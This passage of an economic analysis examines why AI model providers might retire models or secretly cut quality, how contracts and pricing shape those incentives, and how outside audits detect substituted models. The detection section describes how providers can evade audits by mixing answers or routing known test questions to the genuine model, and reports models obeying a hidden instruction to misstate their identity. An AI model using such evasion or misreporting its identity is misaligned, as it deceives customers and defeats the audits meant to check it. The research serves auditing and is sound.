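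Fixing the price by contract may even leave a locked-in customer worse off. Suppose a provider can extract an extra $10 a month from that customer. If the contract leaves the price open, the provider raises it and the customer loses $10. If the contract fixes the price, the provider might instead save $10 by shortening the model's reasoning, which could cost the customer $25 in mistakes. Farrell and Shapiro named this the Principle of Negative Protection in 1989. A promise to keep a snapshot available has the same weakness if it does not cover the serving configuration.

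### When retirement pays

Consider an old model with 1,000 customers. Each yields a margin of $40 a month after the cost of processing that customer's own requests. Keeping the model available costs a further $15,000 a month, whoever uses it. The provider therefore earns

1,000 × $40 − $15,000 = $25,000 a month.

If the provider retires the model, some customers will move to its newer one, where each yields $50, and the others will go to rivals. The provider runs the newer model in any case. If m is the share of customers who move, retirement pays when

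1,000 × m × $50 > $25,000,

which means when more than half of them move.

This calculation leaves out what retirement costs the customers. They all have to repeat their tests, whether they move to the new model or to a rival's. Let the tests cost $200 per customer, and let the old model have another year of useful life. To isolate the effect of testing, assume that customers are otherwise equally satisfied with the replacement and its price, and that rivals sell at cost. The combined gain to the provider and its customers over the year is then

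12 × ($50,000 × m − $25,000) − $200,000.

This is positive only if more than five sixths of the customers move.

| Share who move to the new model | Provider's gain over the year | Customers' testing costs | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −$60,000 | $200,000 | −$260,000 |
| 60% | $60,000 | $200,000 | −$140,000 |
| 90% | $240,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |

If the share is between a half and five sixths, the provider profits from retiring a model even though keeping it would be better overall. The testing costs do not deter the provider, because customers face them whether they stay or leave. Its decision does depend on how the cost of adopting its new model compares with the cost of adopting a rival's. If its new model works with customers' existing software and a rival's does not, more customers will stay, and retirement will be more profitable.

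Keeping a model can also be wasteful. Once only 100 customers are left, they bring in $4,000 a month, but the model costs $15,000 a month to run, so the provider loses $11,000 a month. Repeating all the customers' tests would cost $20,000 once, less than two months of those losses. A provider that promised to keep every model for ever would therefore spend more than its customers save.

### What a binding promise changes

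In the earlier case where 60% of customers would move, the provider would like to tell customers, before any of them has tested the model, that it will keep the model for the full year. How much it gains from this promise depends on whether the promise is binding and whether customers believe it.

If the promise is binding, customers pay the full price and the provider keeps the model. If it is not binding and customers expect the provider to break it, each pays $200 less over the year to offset the expected loss. The provider then gives up $200,000 in revenue and gains only $60,000 by retiring the model, which leaves it $140,000 worse off than with a binding promise. The provider does best when customers believe a promise it is free to break, because it collects the full price and gains another $60,000 from early retirement, while customers lose $200,000.

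A provider benefits from making its promise enforceable if it expects customers to be sceptical, and from being able to back out if its customers are trusting. Customers can learn more from the consequences of breaking the promise than from its wording.

Promising compensation would work better here than banning retirement outright. If the provider had to pay each customer $200 for retiring the model early, it would retire it early only when more than five sixths of customers were going to move, which is also when retirement is worthwhile overall. The right sum would be hard to measure, since testing may take one customer an afternoon and another six months.

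Farrell and Klemperer describe other ways for a company to reassure customers. It can license a second supplier, so that customers can leave without switching costs if it treats them badly. A model provider could do something similar by letting several hosting companies run the same model, or by publishing the weights when it retires the model. A company can also build a reputation for treating old and new customers alike, and outsiders can check fairly easily whether it does.

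The provider and its customers could also bargain after the customers have invested. Retirement gains the provider $5,000 a month, or $5 per customer, and costs each customer $200 over the year, or about $16.67 a month. A monthly fee between $5 and $16.67 per customer for keeping the old model would therefore leave both sides better off than retirement. But customers would be paying again for something they thought they had already bought, and the provider can push the fee towards $16.67 because they have already invested. A promise made before they invest prevents this. The threat to retire the model is credible only if the provider would gain from carrying it out. If only 40% of customers would move, retirement would lose the provider $5,000 a month, and customers who knew this could refuse to pay.

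### Paying to make a product worse

Companies also sometimes weaken a product they continue to sell. In 1990, IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that ran at half the speed of its standard one. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) explained in *Damaged Goods* that a weaker version lets a company sell to people who will not pay the full price without cutting the price for those who will.

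Suppose an AI provider has two potential customers and no running costs. A law firm values the full model at $100 a month and a weakened version at $40. A student values them at $30 and $28. If the provider sells only the full model, it does best to charge $100 and serve only the law firm. It could also sell the weakened version to the student for $27. The law firm would then gain $13 by switching to the weakened version, so the provider has to lower the price of the full model to $87 to prevent this. The provider's revenue rises from $100 to $114, the law firm saves $13 and the student gains $1, so all three are better off.

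With three such students, weakening the model hurts the buyers overall. If the provider sold only the full model, it would charge all four customers $30 each and earn $120. With two versions it earns $168, but the law firm pays $57 more and the students gain only $3 in total. A weakened version helps buyers when it brings in people whom the seller would have priced out, but tends to hurt them when the seller would have served everyone with the better product.

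McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when the practice is profitable. Let v be a customer's value for the full product, λ(v) the same customer's value for the weakened one, and c the cost of supplying either. Offering both versions pays if

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price that the monopolist would charge for the full product alone. With no running costs, this means that the keenest customers must lose the largest proportion of the product's value. The law firm loses 60% and the student about 7%. If every customer lost the same proportion, offering the weakened version would never pay.

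McAfee also ran a small experiment one day in 2006, sending a next-day and a second-day package by FedEx from Pasadena to each of four destinations. The second-day package to nearby San Marino arrived a day early. FedEx held the other three second-day packages in its Los Angeles facility for a day and then shipped them in one day, as it could have done at the start. Four destinations are too few to establish a general practice, and McAfee concluded only that FedEx may reduce the quality of some second-day deliveries.

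A limit on reasoning effort could separate AI customers in the same way, because it harms a long legal analysis more than an answer to a simple homework question. However, McAfee's model applies to weakened products that cost as much to supply as the full ones. Short reasoning saves computation, so a provider without market power might still offer it at a lower price.

The strategy also depends on customers knowing about the difference. The law firm pays $87 because it knows the $27 version is worse. If the provider secretly weakened the cheaper version, customers would have no new reason to pay for the better one. Damaged goods can therefore help explain published tiers, but they explain silent changes poorly. The strategy also gives a provider a reason to keep selling an old model. McAfee noted that a full-featured product can become the weakened version once a better one comes out, and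 the provider does not have to pay to damage it.

### A test with textbooks

Economists can use textbooks to test whether companies release new versions to get rid of old ones. Used copies compete with new ones until a new edition removes most of their value. Iizuka (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of Planned Obsolescence*, found that publishers revised their books more often when competition from used copies increased, which suggests planned obsolescence. But the time since the previous revision also had a significant effect, so he concluded that planned obsolescence alone could not explain the frequent new editions.

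*Durable Goods Price Cycles* (Bond and Iizuka, 2005) used college bookshop data on 397 economics textbooks, covering every semester from 1996 to 2000, to compare prices for the same title over time. The price of new copies rose as the share of used copies grew and when an edition reached its last period. Their explanation is that publishers give up on selling new copies to students who plan to resell them, and charge more to those who want to keep the book.

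Textbook publishers have a lot to gain from eliminating used copies. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Anyone Happy about the College Textbook Market?* reports an estimate by Matt Schmitt and Tongtong Shi that profits might be 42.6% higher without a used market. But students anticipate revisions. NBER's *Are Durable Goods Consumers Forward Looking?* describes a study by Judith Chevalier and Austan Goolsbee, which found that a 1% rise in price reduced sales by 0.9% when a new edition was certain not to appear, and by 2.3% when the chance of one was 50%. Publishers therefore lose some early sales because students expect their copies to become worthless.

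The textbook results apply most directly to developers that publish their weights, because old copies of those models keep competing with new releases. A hosted model has no used copies, so Iizuka's main finding cannot show that a provider would retire one for the same reason. His finding about the time since the last revision may be more relevant, because it suggests that regular new versions do not prove a plan to destroy the old ones.

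### What holds providers back

Retiring a model carries risks for the provider that the basic calculation leaves out. Retirement destroys the investment a customer has made in using the model, as does an update that breaks her prompts, and that investment let the provider charge her more than a rival could. The provider also has to guess in advance how many customers will stay. If it expects 60% to stay and only 40% do, it loses money by retiring the model.

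Customers can easily take some of what they build to another provider. They write prompts in ordinary language, and they can use the same test questions to evaluate any company's model. Farrell and Klemperer note that outside companies may sell converters where suppliers refuse to make their products compatible, and that customers may use several suppliers to make them compete. The rapid turnover that Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter suggests that many users there can already switch easily.

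Growth also gives providers a reason to treat existing customers well. A company that has to offer everyone the same terms must choose between exploiting its existing customers and attracting new ones. In a model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, prices are lower when the market is growing faster, because new customers matter more. A company that needs money quickly has the opposite incentive. Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein found that during recessions, the American supermarket chains under the most financial pressure raised their prices relative to other chains. A provider that is short of cash might likewise retire a model or cut its quality sooner than is good for it in the long term.

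Providers can also sell stability. In the retirement example, customers would each pay up to $16.67 a month to avoid a year's disruption, and together those payments would exceed the $15,000 it costs to keep the model available. A provider that guaranteed availability from the start could charge for it openly, and customers who did not need the guarantee could choose a cheaper service without it.

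These restraints work best for customers who can credibly leave and whose needs are common. A hospital that must spend $20,000 to repeat its safety tests may be one customer among 1,000. The provider would lose $50 a month if the hospital left and would pay none of the testing bill if it stayed. Competition for the other 999 customers may keep prices down without keeping the hospital's model available. The hospital would need a contract that guarantees availability, which it is best placed to negotiate before it runs the first tests.

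## Theory: hidden quality, pricing and reputation

A hospital with guaranteed access to a model can easily tell if the provider withdraws it, because requests for a withdrawn model normally fail. Checking which model wrote an answer is much harder. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes a healthcare company that pays a fixed price per token for the most advanced model to summarise medical notes, while the provider sends some of the notes to a cheaper model and keeps the difference. A bad summary does not prove that the provider switched models, because the most advanced model also sometimes writes bad summaries.

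Economists call it moral hazard when one party can cut effort or quality without the paying party observing it. Suppose a customer pays $10 a month for a million tokens from a model that costs $6 to run, but the provider could secretly use a model that costs $3. The provider earns $4 if it delivers the promised model and $7 if it substitutes the cheaper one. Customers who expect the cheaper model will pay only what that model is worth to them, so a provider that is willing to supply the better one may find no buyers for it.

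### Future profit as a security deposit

Customers who discover a substitution can switch providers. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when that threat keeps a seller honest if no court enforces its promises. They made an assumption that favors reputation, that customers share what they learn freely, so a seller who cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. Even then, a seller whose price only just covers the cost of high quality always cheats, because it earns no profit by staying honest and so loses nothing when customers leave. A seller stays honest only if its price exceeds cost by enough to make future sales worth more than the immediate gain from cheating, a premium that Klein and Leffler liken to protection money.

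Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that high quality must sell for more than it costs. The working paper behind that article, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the price as

H + r(H − L),

where H is the cost of high quality, L is the cost of the lowest quality on sale and r is the interest rate per period. At a rate of 5.3% a month, a model that costs $6 to run must sell for at least $6.16 if customers discover cheating after one month. If they take a year, the price has to be $8.55. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, had already concluded that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay.

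Users of a hosted model may never discover a substitution, so suppose that if the provider uses the cheaper model in a given period, its customers find out in that period with probability q, and all of them then leave for good. Let p be the price of one period's service, and let d be the value today of a dollar received next period.

An honest provider earns p − H each period. Its profit from the next period onwards is worth d(p − H)/(1 − d) today. Cheating for one period gains it H − L and puts that future profit at risk. Honesty therefore pays if

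q × d(p − H)/(1 − d) ≥ H − L,

which rearranges to

q ≥ (1 − d)(H − L) / [d(p − H)].

A provider that planned to cheat every month until someone caught it would face the same threshold. With p = 10, H = 6, L = 3 and d = 0.95, the chance of detection must be at least 4% a month. If the price is $6.50 instead, the minimum rises to 32%. The condition in Shapiro's working paper has the same form, with r divided by the probability that customers observe the true quality.

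### What raises or lowers the threshold

The factor d reflects interest, but it also falls if customers are likely to leave soon for unrelated reasons, such as a rival's better model. Lowering d from 0.95 to 0.8 raises the threshold at a price of $10 from 4% to about 19%. The rapid turnover on OpenRouter therefore makes it easy for customers to punish a dishonest provider, but it also gives the provider less to lose, because many of them would have left anyway. By contrast, Klein and Leffler note that a seller who expects demand to grow needs a smaller premium. If demand grew by 2% a month, the 4% threshold would fall to about 2.4%.

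Customers may also misjudge a product's quality even after using it, a case Rogerson (1980) studied in *Reputation and product quality*. Such mistakes are likely with language models, because the same model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Suppose an honest provider has a 2% chance each month of losing its customers to a false alarm. Its future business is then worth less, and honesty does less to protect it. To deter cheating, the chance of detecting it must now be about 7.4% instead of 4%.

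If a change saves the provider little, a small chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the provider saves 30 cents by rounding the weights more coarsely, instead of $3 by changing the model, the detection rate needed to deter it falls to 0.4%. But coarser rounding may also be much harder to notice. If customers detect the full substitution 5% of the time and the rounding 0.2% of the time, only the rounding is profitable. The same reasoning applies to sending a tenth of the traffic to the cheaper model. A provider deciding how far to cut quality would look for the change that saves the most money per percentage point of detection risk, which may be a slight or occasional one. How often outsiders detect such changes in practice is an empirical question.

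Customers who can test a model may protect those who cannot. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* considers sellers who stay honest even when they ignore future sales, because some buyers can see quality and would immediately refuse a worse product. In the example with a $10 price, a provider that cheats earns $7 from each customer who cannot tell and nothing from the rest, while an honest one earns $4 from every customer. If the provider ignored the future, at least 43% of customers would have to be able to tell for cheating not to earn more than honesty. This protection also depends on the provider being unable to recognise those customers and give only them the better model.

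### Thin margins and company-wide losses

The threshold rises steeply as the price approaches the cost of serving the promised model. In the example, even certain detection would not keep the provider honest at a price below $6.16. Below $6, the provider loses money on each customer it serves properly, so it benefits when a customer leaves, unless it expects to make a profit later.

The expectation of a higher price later can be enough to keep a provider honest. Suppose a provider charges $5 a month for two years to win customers and expects to charge $10 a month after that. It loses $1 a month on each customer at first, but a customer who stays is still worth having, so a 29% monthly chance of detection would keep the provider honest at the start. If investors or managers stopped believing in the later price, the provider would lose that reason to stay honest.

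The relevant margin is the one on serving another request, which a company's published profit or loss doesn't reveal. A provider might collect $10 million a month from customers, spend $6 million on answering them and $8 million on training its next model, and report a loss of $4 million. If its customers left, it would lose $10 million in revenue and save only $6 million in serving costs, so it has as much to lose as a provider with the same customers and no training costs. Conversely, a profitable company may lose money on its heaviest subscribers and be better off without them.

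Money that a provider has already spent on training can support its reputation. Klein and Leffler distinguish costs that a seller could recover by closing down from costs it could not, such as an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. Unrecoverable costs work like collateral, because the seller needs continuing sales to earn the money back. A developer that has trained its own model has a lot of money tied up in this way, although some of the model's value may survive in its successors. A hosting company that downloads free weights and rents processors by the hour has much less, so it could close down cheaply after customers caught it cheating.

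Company-wide losses do matter if they threaten the provider's survival, because d then falls. In the extreme case, Klein and Leffler show that no premium can guarantee quality if everyone knows when a seller will stop trading. Customers expect the seller to cheat in the last period, so the seller has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Retiring a single model on an announced date need not have this effect, provided that customers who receive poor service in its final months can refuse to buy the provider's next model.

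### What each way of charging rewards

Besides substituting a cheaper model, a provider can in practice change how long the model thinks, and the form of the price determines which changes are profitable. The table extends the same example to a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each. The promised model gets 80% of them right. The cheaper model and a version of the promised model that writes half as many tokens each cost the provider $3 and get 50% right. Padding doubles the number of tokens without improving the answers. Honest service brings in $10 in revenue under all three forms of pricing.

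| What the provider does | Profit at $10 per million tokens | Profit from a $10 flat fee | Profit at 1.25 cents per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the promised service | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Substitutes the cheaper model | $7.00 | $7.00 | $3.25 |
| Halves the number of tokens | $2.00 | $7.00 | $3.25 |
| Doubles the number of tokens | $8.00 | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |

Providers can profit from substituting a cheaper model under either common form of payment, but only payment per token rewards padding. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, also describe this danger. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, prove that when payment depends only on time, the cheaper model is always more profitable if the provider knows when the contract will end and nothing else discourages substitution.

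A provider paid per token can charge for tokens the model never generated. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer would then pay twice as much for the same word.

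If providers had to publish the probability of each token, customers could challenge an implausible division of the text into tokens. Finding the longest plausible division would then be computationally hard in general, but a provider could overcharge without finding it. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple program that splits some tokens, checks whether the result is still plausible and reports the original if it isn't. On 600 real prompts, it raised the bill for a small Llama model by up to 11.2% when the model's settings allowed many unlikely tokens, but by only 0.28% under tighter settings. The proportional gain in profit was larger for providers with thinner margins. To remove the reward for splitting words, Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. Providers would still gain from substituting a cheaper model, since they could charge the same price per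 character.

Hidden reasoning gives providers more room to pad bills. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, tested four OpenAI reasoning models and found between 25 and 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every token of the answer, all charged to the customer. They also trained small neural networks to predict how much reasoning a problem needed, using published reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The predictions fell within 25% of the true length less than a third of the time, which suggests that customers would find it difficult to dispute a bill. They argue that a provider can profit by both substituting a cheaper model and inflating the token count. If it generates a million tokens on a model priced at $6 per million but bills for 1.2 million tokens from one priced at $10, it collects $12 for a service worth $6.

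A reward for more computation is not always bad for the customer. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, compared metered prices with fixed ones for a provider that can try a problem several times before it answers. Suppose the provider rents processors by the hour. When it increases the number of attempts, its profit changes by

(price per token × extra tokens) − (rent × extra processor time)

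under metering. A fixed price eliminates the first term, so extra attempts can only reduce profit. If the provider instead pays its cloud supplier a share of revenue or a flat fee for capacity, extra attempts cost it nothing, and the fixed price leaves it indifferent. The motive to cut computation therefore depends partly on a contract that the customer never sees.

Whether metering or a fixed price is better overall depends on what a correct answer is worth. If extra attempts raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 70% and cost 6 cents in computation and waiting, they are worthwhile when the answer is worth more than 60 cents. A provider can make too many attempts at a homework question under metering, or too few at a question about a lease under a fixed price. On 106 programming tasks, Feng and Stiller found that metering rewarded extra computation in every configuration they could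 price, because bills rose faster than running costs. Their analysis assumes that customers know the average quality they will receive, so it can explain which way a provider would want to change quality, but not whether the provider would hide the change.

Competition can discourage providers from padding output with extra tokens when customers compare the cost of a finished task. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) advertises that the company trained GPT-5.6 to do more work per token, and that the model's largest version beat Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding tasks at less than half the cost. A provider that charged only by the token, and whose customers couldn't switch, would have little reason to advertise using fewer tokens.

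### Busy hours

The cost of providing a full-quality answer also varies through the day. Suppose a provider owns enough processors to produce 100 such answers a minute and sells each for 10 cents. At 3 a.m. it receives 60 requests a minute, so a shortcut would free processors it has no other use for and save little beyond electricity. At 3 p.m. it receives 150 requests a minute, turns away 50 of them and loses $5 a minute in sales. If storing the model's weights less precisely lets it produce 150 answers a minute, it collects that $5.

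The gain from cheating, H − L, is therefore much larger at peak hours. If it rises from $3 to $12 for a provider whose average margin is unchanged, the detection threshold rises from 4% to about 16%. A provider that sells subscriptions earns nothing directly from the extra answers, but it avoids delays and error messages. Users notice those at once but may not notice a slightly worse answer.

Scarcity can also weaken the penalty, because a provider that loses a customer gets some processor time back. If it could rent out that time at a profit of $3.50, losing the customer would cost it only 50 cents of a $4 margin, and the threshold would again be 32%. The penalty remains large if the discovery drives away everyone who was waiting to buy.

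OpenAI said in July 2026 that demand for models was growing faster than computing capacity, so providers must choose how to ration it. They can do so openly, through queues, usage limits or higher prices at busy times, or quietly, by lowering quality. If a provider lowered quality, its answers should be worst at the busiest hours and just after popular launches, and customers who tested at night would miss the problem.

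### Paying for good answers

Providers are tempted to substitute models because customers pay the same for good and bad answers, so contract theorists propose paying more for good ones. A penalty for substitution also helps. A $30 refund would lower the threshold in the $6.50 example from 32% to about 8%, but the customer would have to prove the substitution. With payment for performance, the customer only has to judge the answer.

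In the contract that Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen analyse, the customer announces a payment for each possible score, the provider chooses a model, and an automatic evaluator scores the answer. Take the simplest case, in which an answer passes or fails. If the better model passes a share a of the time and the cheaper one a share b, a payment t for each pass makes the better model at least as profitable when

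t ≥ (H − L) / (a − b).

Suppose the better model costs $3 more to run and passes a test 80% of the time, while the cheaper model passes 50% of the time. The customer must then pay $10 per pass to keep the provider from substituting the cheaper model. If the cheaper model passes 74% of the time, the payment must be $50. The contract is therefore more expensive when the models are harder to tell apart, although customers also lose less from substitution. When the test has many possible scores, the minimum budget is the cost gap divided by a measure of how much the models' scores differ. Finding the best contract is equivalent to finding the best statistical test of which model answered.

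Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts from benchmark results for Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models, assuming the provider had promised the largest version. Payments had to be higher for entry-level programming problems than for a harder set, because the smaller models came closer to the largest on the easy problems. A customer who did not know the provider's costs had to pay about 15% more. For conversation, where answers were scored from 1 to 10, the contract with the smallest budget paid nothing for poor answers, a basic rate for middling ones and a bonus for the best. The calculations used benchmark questions and estimated energy costs, so they do not show what a real provider would do if offered such a contract.

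The provider may choose both the model and how long that model reasons. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) give the provider a fixed share of the result's value and find that it switches to the better model once the share passes a threshold. For example, if the better model creates $20 of value at a cost of $6 and the cheaper one creates $10 at a cost of $2, the provider needs a share of at least 40% to choose the better model. They fitted their contract model to six pairs of open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning programs playing the customer and the provider settled close to the predicted contract.

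Judging answers costs money too. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) let the customer run a cheap check first and pay for a careful one only when the first result warrants it. They show that a computer can find the best contract efficiently if there are only a few models or a few possible results, or if the two checks are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model. In general, the problem is intractable even to approximate. The cost of checking can also cancel the gain from using a better model. If that model is worth $1 more than it costs and the only informative check costs $1, the customer gains nothing by ordering the better model.

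They tested the idea on existing ratings of three OpenAI models, of which GPT-4o was the most expensive. The cheap check measured whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the careful one was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the customer paid 3 cents for a long answer without further inspection, but sent short answers for comparison and paid 47 cents for each one that won. If a winning answer was worth $2, the customer gained $1.00 per question on average, 14% more than under the best contract without a second stage. In a second experiment, with software repairs, the best policy depended on the price of a test. When tests were cheap, the customer ran more of them after a perfect first result. When they cost more, the customer ran more only after a complete failure, and at still higher prices the customer ran no further tests.

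Both designs assume that the parties know how long they will deal with each other, but API customers can leave whenever they like. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar show that this undermines two natural contracts. Suppose a customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider collects a single payment whichever model it uses, so it cares only about the cost of reaching that success. On a benchmark of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run, so a first success would cost about 2.8 times as much with Opus. The second contract pays only for an unbroken run of successes. If the customer leaves at the first failure, the provider never receives anything and might as well use the cheaper model.

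Their solution is to look at the whole record whenever the customer leaves and to pay a fixed sum if the promised model was at least as likely as the cheaper one to produce it. Let the models again pass 80% and 50% of the time. After two passes and a failure, the ratio of the two probabilities is

(0.5/0.8)² × (0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.98,

so the provider gets paid. After one pass and one failure the ratio is about 1.56, and it gets nothing. An honest provider can therefore go unpaid through bad luck. The customer can make this rarer by demanding stronger evidence before refusing payment, but must then offer a larger sum. In calculations with the same benchmark, a contract designed to secure Claude Sonnet 4.5 against substitution by Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made every other Claude model on the list less profitable for the provider.

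These contracts require a customer with enough bargaining power to set the terms, as Velasevic and colleagues acknowledge. Artola Velasco and colleagues observe that providers set prices on their own and leave users little leverage. A large hospital group might negotiate payment by results, but a clerk with a monthly subscription could not. Some sellers already offer payment by results. According to *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), the software company Intercom charges for each customer-service conversation that its AI agent resolves. The weak point of such pricing is the definition of success. If a conversation counted as resolved whenever the customer stopped replying, the seller would also be paid for answers that drove people away.

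### Saving money without lowering quality

A provider can spend less on each answer without cheating its customers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had helped rewrite the low-level programs that run on its processors, and that this and related work had cut the total cost of serving models by 20%. The model also ran hundreds of experiments to improve the small draft model used in speculative decoding, and the improvements yielded over 15% more tokens from the same resources. Distributing requests better between machines brought further savings. None of these methods requires a worse answer, and OpenAI said it aimed to serve more tokens on the same hardware while preserving intelligence and reliability.

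The post mentions software for checking that the rewritten programs compute correctly, but it doesn't give measurements of answer quality before and after the changes. Frequent rewriting can also introduce mistakes, and providers have acknowledged such mistakes. Still, a provider with skilled engineers can choose among ways to cut costs, and those that leave answers intact carry no risk of losing customers.

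Efficiency can also strengthen the incentive to be honest. Suppose the costs of both models in the example fall by 20%, to $4.80 and $2.40. If the price stays at $6.50, the margin grows from 50 cents to $1.70, and the detection threshold drops from 32% to about 7%. If competition pushes the price down to $5.30, the margin is 50 cents again and the threshold is still about 25%. Customers rarely know which case applies. As Klein and Leffler note, buyers who do not know a seller's costs cannot infer its margin from its price. A $5.30 offer could therefore come from an efficient provider or from one that has switched to the cheaper model.

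## Controlled experiments: can an outsider detect a substituted model?

A customer who can't judge a model's quality from its price can still test its answers. Suppose a law firm pays a hosting company for access to Llama 3.1 and also has a trusted copy of the model, downloaded from Meta. It can send the same prompts to both and compare the results. A single pair of answers proves little, because a language model chooses each token partly at random. Answers can vary even with this randomness switched off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times without deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs, because small rounding differences vary with how busy the machine is. The firm therefore has to test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

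Two numbers describe how well a test detects a substituted model. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest service. Power is the probability that it flags a dishonest one, which is also the detection risk that a provider weighs before cheating. A test can always gain power by flagging more services, but it will then raise more false alarms. Sun and colleagues want auditors to keep false alarms rare, since wrongly accusing honest providers would undermine trust in auditing.

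### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. The tester takes two answers to the same prompt, lines them up and counts the positions at which they have the same token. Averaging this count over many pairs gives the statistic:

(matches within the trusted set) + (matches within the service's set) − 2 × (matches between the sets).

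Suppose two 50-token answers from the trusted copy agree in 12 places on average, and so do two answers from the service. The statistic is 0 if an answer from the copy and one from the service also agree in 12 places on average, and 6 if they agree in only 9. To test whether chance could produce a 6, the tester randomly splits all the answers into two groups, recalculates the statistic and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the service differs from the copy.

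Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models, asking each to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect versions with less precise weights or a hidden watermark. It detected every complete swap between models, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters of them.

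They then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one company's service for one model, and the audit covered nine companies selling access to four Llama models. Companies commonly run the weights at either 32 or 16 bits, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both versions. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. All of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

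A failed test showed that a provider's answers were different, but not why. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, which might suggest a different model. But they were also less varied than the trusted copy's, which a change in the sampling settings could also cause. Different answers were not always worse, either. On programming problems, the test statistic explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services.

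### A provider that tries to avoid detection

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several detection methods against a provider that wants to escape notice. The simplest is to ask the model what it is. Models usually named their model family, but answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. When a hidden instruction told them to claim to be Llama, they usually did so instead of naming their own family.

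Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish a model's original version from its 8-bit version, it was right about half the time, the same as guessing. Benchmarks also failed to reveal the difference. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A provider could also recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

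Mixing answers from the original and substituted models was the most effective defence against Model Equality Testing. When a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service that had made no substitution. With smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. These results conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found the test good at detecting 8-bit weights, so the 77.4% figure may not apply to a new model.

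Among the software methods, token probabilities gave the clearest signal of a substituted model, because a small change to the weights shifts the probabilities even when the text stays the same. But the tester needs a trusted copy of the original model for comparison, and the provider has to supply the probabilities. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider.

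### Counting answers the model would rarely write

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that deals better with mixing. It builds on the observation that honest providers serve the same model with different temperatures (the setting for how much randomness the model uses), penalties for repeated words or default system prompts. These choices shift all the answers a little. But a provider that substitutes another model for a tenth of requests produces a few answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write.

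The audit has three steps. First, a trusted copy of the claimed model reads each answer and calculates its surprisal, which is higher when the copy would have given the chosen tokens a low probability. The program compares this with the surprisal of a typical answer:

z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

If an answer's surprisal is 155, when 120 would be typical and the standard deviation is 10, its score is 3.5.

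Second, the program allows for the provider's unknown settings. It recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures, from 0.30 to 1.80, and keeps the temperature at which the sum of the whole batch's scores is closest to zero.

Third, it counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor first simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that 95% of audits stay within for each configuration, and takes the highest of these counts. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the threshold was 7, so the program flagged a service if 8 or more of its 200 answers still scored above 3.

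The experiment used 143,955 real responses, which cost about $30 to collect. Mei and colleagues counted 26 of the tested endpoints as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Google's Gemma-4-31B. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. In thousands of simulated audits of each honest endpoint, the highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%, and most endpoints had rates well below 1%. However, the researchers classified endpoints as honest from the providers' descriptions and a short check of whether they obeyed the temperature setting. They could not inspect the machines, so a provider secretly mixing models could have counted as honest.

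To measure how often the audit detects substitution, the researchers mixed real answers from six other models into answers from a trusted copy. The table shows the detection rate when another model answered 10% of requests.

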